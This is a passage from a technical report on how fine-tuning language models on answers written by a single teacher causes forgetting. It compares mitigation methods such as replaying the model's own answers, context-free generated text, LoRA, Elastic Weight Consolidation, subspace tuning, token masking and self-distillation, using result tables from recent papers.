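A researcher could take 10,000 answers and have one model rewrite each in five styles, such as an encyclopaedia entry, a friendly explanation, a short memo, a list and a letter. This would give five single-style datasets. A sixth, mixed dataset would contain one randomly chosen version of each answer. The researcher would then fine-tune a copy of the student on each dataset with the same settings, and compare the copy trained on the mixed dataset with the average of the other five.

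In this design, every dataset covers the same facts once, so the mixture gains no advantage from repetition or paraphrasing. On average, the mixture's texts are as long, as accurate and as familiar to the student as those in the single-style sets. The random choice of style matters because a style that always appeared with medicine, for example, would become a clue to the topic.

The gradient argument predicts a moderate benefit. If the student initially gave each style a probability of 1%, the available gain from learning the style would fall from 4.6 nats per document for a single style to about 3.0 for the mixture. It is still unclear whether this reduction would help the student retain more old facts. Researchers could find out by testing facts that the student knew before fine-tuning, showing the expected form of answer in the prompt, and accepting any correct wording.

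The biggest practical risk is that rewriting changes the content. About 5% of ChatGPT's rewrites for Zhang and Wu were faulty. Some rewriters also invent details. When Allen-Zhu and Li asked a Llama model to turn six facts about a fictional man into a biography, it added an internship with a real US senator. Such a detail is a new fact for the student to learn, and learning new facts can itself cause forgetting.

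A check for missing facts wouldn't catch such additions. A safer method is to list the claims in each answer before and after rewriting, then look for both missing and added claims. If one version of an answer fails, the researcher should drop that answer from all six datasets so that their content still matches.

The choice of rewriter also matters. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) used both GPT-4o and the student, Llama-2-7B, to rephrase documents. GPT-4o writes better paraphrases, but its pretraining data may have covered the subject, so it could add facts that aren't in the document. The student is less likely to do that, and it usually assigns a higher probability to its own wording than to GPT-4o's.

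A developer who adds variety may also choose styles that are less familiar to the student, which can be a problem. For example, rewrites by outside models harmed Qwen3.5-4B more than its own rewrites did. Developers could identify the least familiar styles before training by measuring the student's perplexity on a sample of each, leaving out the instruction that produced the sample.

Finally, a dataset in five styles may be less varied than it looks. Some of the original teacher's habits would probably survive in all five versions, as such habits survived paraphrasing in Sun and colleagues' tests. A classifier trained to tell the five styles apart wouldn't detect these shared habits. A better check is to train a classifier to distinguish the rewritten answers from other authors' answers to the same prompts, then test it on a style left out of training.

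## Protecting the model without changing the style of the data

A developer who has 10,000 answers from one teacher and doesn't want to rewrite them all can instead limit how much training on them affects the rest of the model. The developer can mix in text that the model wrote before fine-tuning, penalise changes to its predictions or weights, or leave some tokens out of the loss. Trials of these methods show how much harm they can prevent when all the answers share one style.

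### Text written from no prompt

Ideally, fine-tuning would teach the new task and leave the model's predictions for all other text alone. Bansal and Sanghavi (2026), in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, express this as a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model $p_0$ and the fine-tuned model $p_\theta$:

$$\text{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_0}[\log p_0(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_0}[\log p_\theta(x)]$$

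The averages are over texts $x$ sampled from the original model. Only the second term depends on the new weights, and it is the ordinary next-token loss on those texts, so training on samples from the original model approximates the penalty. Bansal and Sanghavi generate these samples by prompting the original model with only the marker that begins a document.

OLMo-1B, a base model with about a billion parameters, was fine-tuned on roughly 400,000 math problems with worked solutions. The general score averages results on commonsense tests and three broader benchmarks.

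| Training | General score | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 1.6 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 23.6 | 29.5 |
| With context-free text | 28.2 | 29.3 |
| With OLMo's own pretraining text | 24.7 | 15.1 |
| With OLMo's own answers to the mathematics problems | 25.1 | 19.7 |
| LoRA | 28.2 | 20.2 |

Context-free text prevented about four fifths of the loss while barely lowering mathematics performance. One generated text for every ten training problems was enough to give 27.6 and 28.4. OLMo's own answers did badly because many of them were wrong.

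The poor result for pretraining text is surprising, since Bethune and colleagues prevented most forgetting with just 1% of it. Bansal and Sanghavi suggest that real web text is too noisy, but they didn't test this. The comparison also slightly favors their method, because they chose the best-performing amount of context-free text. With equal amounts of each, context-free text scored 27.4 and 26.0. Most of the gap in the table comes from one set of reasoning tasks, and the commonsense scores were nearly identical. MMLU isn't informative here because OLMo-1B scored at about chance on it from the start.

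*Forgetting in Language Models* suggests the loss function as another possible reason. In the Verilog experiment, next-token training on another model's pretraining corpus increased forgetting. A divergence penalty on the same corpus worked as well as one on the model's own text. Next-token training teaches the model to write like the corpus, while the penalty only compares predictions on it.

Bansal and Sanghavi also trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, on 32,000 medical explanations written by language models. Its score on AIME 2024 fell from 45.0 to 35.8 with standard fine-tuning but rose to 51.7 with context-free text. Its average on medical questions was also higher with context-free text, at 52.5 compared with 48.1 after standard fine-tuning. The model trained with context-free text probably kept more of its habit of checking its work, since it wrote "Wait" 4.2 times per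 medical answer, compared with 2.4 after standard fine-tuning and 4.9 originally. Context-free text helped less on GPQA-Diamond, which needs more scientific knowledge. The score there fell from 49.0 to 43.4 with standard fine-tuning and to 44.4 with context-free text.

### Where a penalty has to apply

In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) taught new facts to three chat models with roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters each. In each of six settings, one model learned 9,600 question-answer pairs about either energy and engineering or recent biomedical research. The answers averaged only about 30 tokens.

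Most of the damage from standard fine-tuning was evidently to how the models answered. Scores on four tests that require written answers fell by an average of 35 points, while the MMLU score, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the models gave to the answer options, fell by only 0.4. Typical replies on an instruction-following test shrank from 190 words to 20. When asked for a letter encouraging a friend to vote, one model wrote a single sentence.

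To prevent forgetting, Shi and colleagues had each original model answer 9,600 general instructions once. During fine-tuning, they penalised divergence from the original model's predictions at every token of those answers. The next table compares this method with penalties or extra training on other text. Forgetting is the average drop across all five tests, and learning is the gain on questions about the new facts.

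| Text used for protection | Forgetting | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1 | 15.2 |
| The short answers in the training data | 20.6 | 14.0 |
| Text the model wrote from no prompt | 9.2 | 15.6 |
| Another source's answers to general instructions | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| The model's own answers, next-token training | 3.1 | 15.0 |
| The model's own answers, divergence penalty | 2.4 | 15.5 |

A penalty on the training answers opposes the change that training on them is meant to produce, and it barely constrains the model's behaviour elsewhere. It also covered only about a tenth as many tokens as the other penalties, which may partly explain why it helped less. Applying the penalty to text generated without a prompt helped much more, but a chat model rarely has to write such text.

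In the two rows for next-token training on general instructions, the instructions and loss were the same, but outside answers allowed more than twice as much forgetting as the model's own. In SmolLM3-3B, outside answers also lowered MMLU by 18.2 points in one subject and 12.3 in the other, while no other method lowered it by more than 4.6. Adding another style to the training data helped less than adding the model's own, as the unfamiliarity account predicts.

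InstructReplay didn't protect the knowledge that MMLU measures, however. That score fell by 1.3 points on average, slightly more than with standard fine-tuning.

### Limits on the weights

LoRA limits the change in the weights by design. In 2024, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* reported that it reduces both learning and forgetting compared with full fine-tuning, but results vary a lot. In Shi and colleagues' trials, LoRA halved forgetting but cut the learning of new facts by two thirds, from 15.2 points to 5.1. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, a 205-million-parameter model learned less with LoRA and also forgot more. That experiment used the same low learning rate for LoRA as for full fine-tuning, which may not have suited LoRA.

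LoRA may also leave much of its capacity unused. Sawada and Goyal found in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) that LoRA's updates concentrate in far fewer directions than the rank allows. Adding a penalty that spreads the updates across more directions improved predictions of Wikipedia text at every rank they tested from 16 up.

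A more selective method protects the weights that matter most for earlier abilities. It adds the penalty

$$\lambda \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^0)^2$$

where $\theta_i^0$ is the starting value of weight $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $F_i$ is the average squared gradient for that weight on text that represents the old abilities, so it is large where a small change would do a lot of harm.

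Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, applied this to the LoRA weights of Llama-3.2-3B while teaching it school mathematics. The model scored 64.9% on common sense, compared with 60.9% for plain LoRA, and 24.0% on mathematics, compared with 24.8%. The difference in mathematics is within the variation between runs. When they penalised all weights equally, the model scored slightly higher on common sense but only 18.4% on mathematics. They estimated $F_i$ from the same three benchmarks that they used to test retention, which favours the method, although estimating it from a single benchmark also improved retention on the others.

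The original version of this method, Elastic Weight Consolidation, covers all the weights. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (Scholz, Thulke and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven ways of protecting Llama models, and this one came out best. With it, the 8B model's general score fell by 1.7 points instead of 11.0 after training on a million Spanish–English sentence pairs, and translation quality did not drop.

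But the same model became much worse at following instructions about the tone, grammatical gender and length of a translation. Its score on following them fell from 71.1 to 35.3, close to the 32.3 after standard fine-tuning. When told to be formal, it still used the informal Spanish "contigo". Scholz and colleagues suspect that translation data keep changing the weights needed to follow these instructions, whereas general abilities depend mostly on other weights. If so, a penalty on weights might preserve a model's facts and still let one teacher's style replace the others.

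### Subspace tuning

Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, protect directions in weight space instead of individual weights. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple parts, each of which detects one direction in the input and produces one direction in the output, with a certain strength. Their method, subspace tuning, protects the strongest 99% of these directions. If $U$ and $V$ hold the protected output and input directions, it replaces each update $\Delta W$ with

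$$(I - UU^\top)\,\Delta W\,(I - VV^\top)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this leaves 41 free directions on each side. The update can then vary in only 41 × 41 = 1,681 ways, compared with almost 17 million without the restriction.

The restriction has to be applied after Adam computes its step, because Adam rescales the gradient separately for each weight, which can push the step back into protected directions. In a small test on Qwen2.5-0.5B, restricting only the gradient left 69% of the total change outside the permitted directions.

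Two of the training sets resemble the data this report is about, because a single teacher model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote all of the roughly 9,000 explanations in each. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The general score is the average of five tests, which cover science, broad knowledge, mathematics, programming and instruction-following.

| Training | Pathology | General score after pathology | Medicine | General score after medicine |
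|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3 | 81.0 | 74.8 | 81.0 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 80.4 | 34.7 | 72.9 | 36.3 |
| Subspace tuning, fixed directions | 77.3 | 77.2 | 72.4 | 78.9 |
| Subspace tuning, directions updated every 10 steps | 82.1 | 72.3 | 76.6 | 71.2 |
| Self-distillation | 84.9 | 62.0 | 79.6 | 66.3 |
| Self-distillation and subspace tuning, updated | 83.2 | 79.4 | 77.5 | 79.0 |

Standard fine-tuning lowered the model's programming score from 91.5 to 0.6 after pathology and to zero after medicine. With fixed directions, subspace tuning kept nearly all the general abilities but also prevented any measurable gain from the data, and the model finished slightly below its starting score in both subjects. Recomputing the protected directions from the current weights every 10 steps allowed some learning but lowered general ability by about nine points.

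A divergence penalty on the training answers did not protect the model's general performance. Chavan and colleagues tested the reverse divergence on financial questions. Without the penalty, the general score fell from 78.0 to 23.6. With the strongest penalty, it fell to 10.6, and accuracy on the financial questions dropped from 73.4 to 66.0. Shi and colleagues' forward penalty also did little on the training answers, so the direction of the divergence is probably not the main problem.

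Small models benefited less. After five passes through a set of science problems, subspace tuning with fixed directions lowered Qwen3-1.7B's general ability by 8.0 points, compared with 0.9 for the 8B and 14B models. It is also unclear which directions are best to leave free. *Least but not Last* (Quercia, Bangun and colleagues, 2026) found that starting LoRA from directions of intermediate strength gave a better balance than starting from the strongest or the weakest.

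### Leaving out unlikely tokens

If unfamiliar text does the harm, a developer could exclude the least familiar tokens from the loss. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) excluded every token to which the original model gave a probability below 40%, usually 20% to 24% of the total. These tokens stay in the text as context.

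Standard fine-tuning on Python problems lowered Gemma 2 2B's scores on other tasks by 38% of their original value, and even its Python score fell by 22%. With masking, neither changed noticeably. Llama 3 8B also kept its other abilities with masking, and its Python score rose by 3%.

The standard runs were unusually destructive, which makes masking look better than it is. Removing a random quarter of the tokens reduced Gemma's losses on other tasks to 8.6%, and removing the most predictable quarter reduced them to 7.9%. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on which tokens the researchers removed. Lowering the learning rate by a factor of 200 without masking reduced the losses to 4.7%.

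Masking is especially unsuited to teaching facts, because a fact the model doesn't know usually involves an unlikely token, which masking removes. Shi and colleagues tested dynamic fine-tuning, which only gives unlikely tokens less weight. Models trained this way gained just 2.9 points on the new facts, compared with 15.2 for standard training, and forgot slightly more. In Scholz and colleagues' tests, a 1B model learned Amharic translation more slowly with masking, and the 8B model forgot more than it did with standard fine-tuning.

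### Learning from examples in the model's own words

Self-distillation lets the student learn from an example answer without copying its wording. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and its teacher is a copy of itself that can see the example. The original data stay unchanged, but the student no longer imitates them directly. The paper reports better learning and much less forgetting than with standard fine-tuning.

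*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that the student learned more and forgot less when it kept writing new answers as it trained than when it was given ordinary fine-tuning on the helped model's saved answers.

In Chavan and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-8B, self-distillation gave the highest scores in pathology and medicine but still lowered general ability by 15 to 19 points, mostly because instruction-following fell from 85.6 to about 24. Answers from another reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, began citing a "reference solution" that the prompt didn't contain. This resembles the misplaced confidence that Kim and colleagues found in answers written with access to a solution. Adding subspace tuning made such citations much rarer and, in the Qwen tests, prevented most of the remaining loss of general ability.

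### The methods compared

The figures below are rounded to whole points or percentages. Each pair gives the result with standard fine-tuning, then with the method. The trials used different models and tests, so comparisons within a row are more informative than comparisons between rows.

| Method and trial | What it needs | Forgetting | Gain on the new task | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free text, Bansal and Sanghavi, OLMo-1B | Text from the original model | 6 → 1 | 28 → 28 | Generating the text |
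| Replay of own answers, Shi and colleagues | General instructions and a frozen copy of the model | 28 → 2 | 15 → 15 | Twice as many texts per step |
| LoRA, Shi and colleagues | Nothing further | 28 → 14 | 15 → 5 | None; it saves memory |
| Elastic Weight Consolidation, Scholz and colleagues, 8B | General instruction data | 11 → 2 | 1 → 1 | Storing the original weights and their importance |
| Subspace tuning, updated, Chavan and colleagues, four subjects | Only the weights | 43 → 6 | 5 → 9 | 5% to 38% more time per step |
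| Self-distillation, Chavan and colleagues, four subjects | A model that can use an example | 43 → 21 | 5 → 9 | Generating answers during training |
| Token masking, Wu and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | One pass through the data beforehand | 38% → 0% | −22% → 0% | About five minutes |

For a small chat model, replaying its own answers looks like the best default. It worked in all six settings, didn't slow the learning of facts, and took at most 2.2 hours of GPU time per model on the biomedical data. Subspace tuning is attractive when no suitable instructions are available, but it protected models least at the sizes where developers are most likely to need it.

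### What this means for the uniformity account

Developers don't need stylistic variety to prevent forgetting. Qwen3-8B kept most of its general ability after training on thousands of explanations from one teacher, although nobody had varied the style. This result doesn't show that uniformity was harmless in the unprotected runs, because a limit on the weights would block damage from a shared style, an unfamiliar style or new facts equally well.

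Replay is an even less direct test, because it makes the training data as a whole less uniform. Suppose the model gives the teacher's style a probability of 1% and its own style 99%. If half the texts are in each style, the most the model can gain by adjusting its style prior falls from 4.6 nats per text to

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 1.6$$

The uniformity account therefore also predicts that replay will help. Subspace tuning and Elastic Weight Consolidation are cleaner tests because they add no text to the training data, but they can't show which possible cause is responsible either.

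It is also unclear how much knowledge these methods preserved. In Shi and colleagues' trials, there was almost no loss on MMLU to prevent. In Chavan and colleagues' pathology trial, the MMLU-Pro score fell from 73.0 to 48.6 with standard fine-tuning, but only to 67.0 with fixed subspace tuning. However, the model had to write out its answers and had become very bad at following instructions, so some of that difference may come from badly formatted answers rather than lost knowledge.

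Researchers could resolve much of this by comparing single-style and mixed-style datasets, as proposed, both with and without subspace tuning. If mixing styles helps only the models trained without subspace tuning, the two methods probably prevent the same harm. If it helps neither group, uniform style is unlikely to be the cause.
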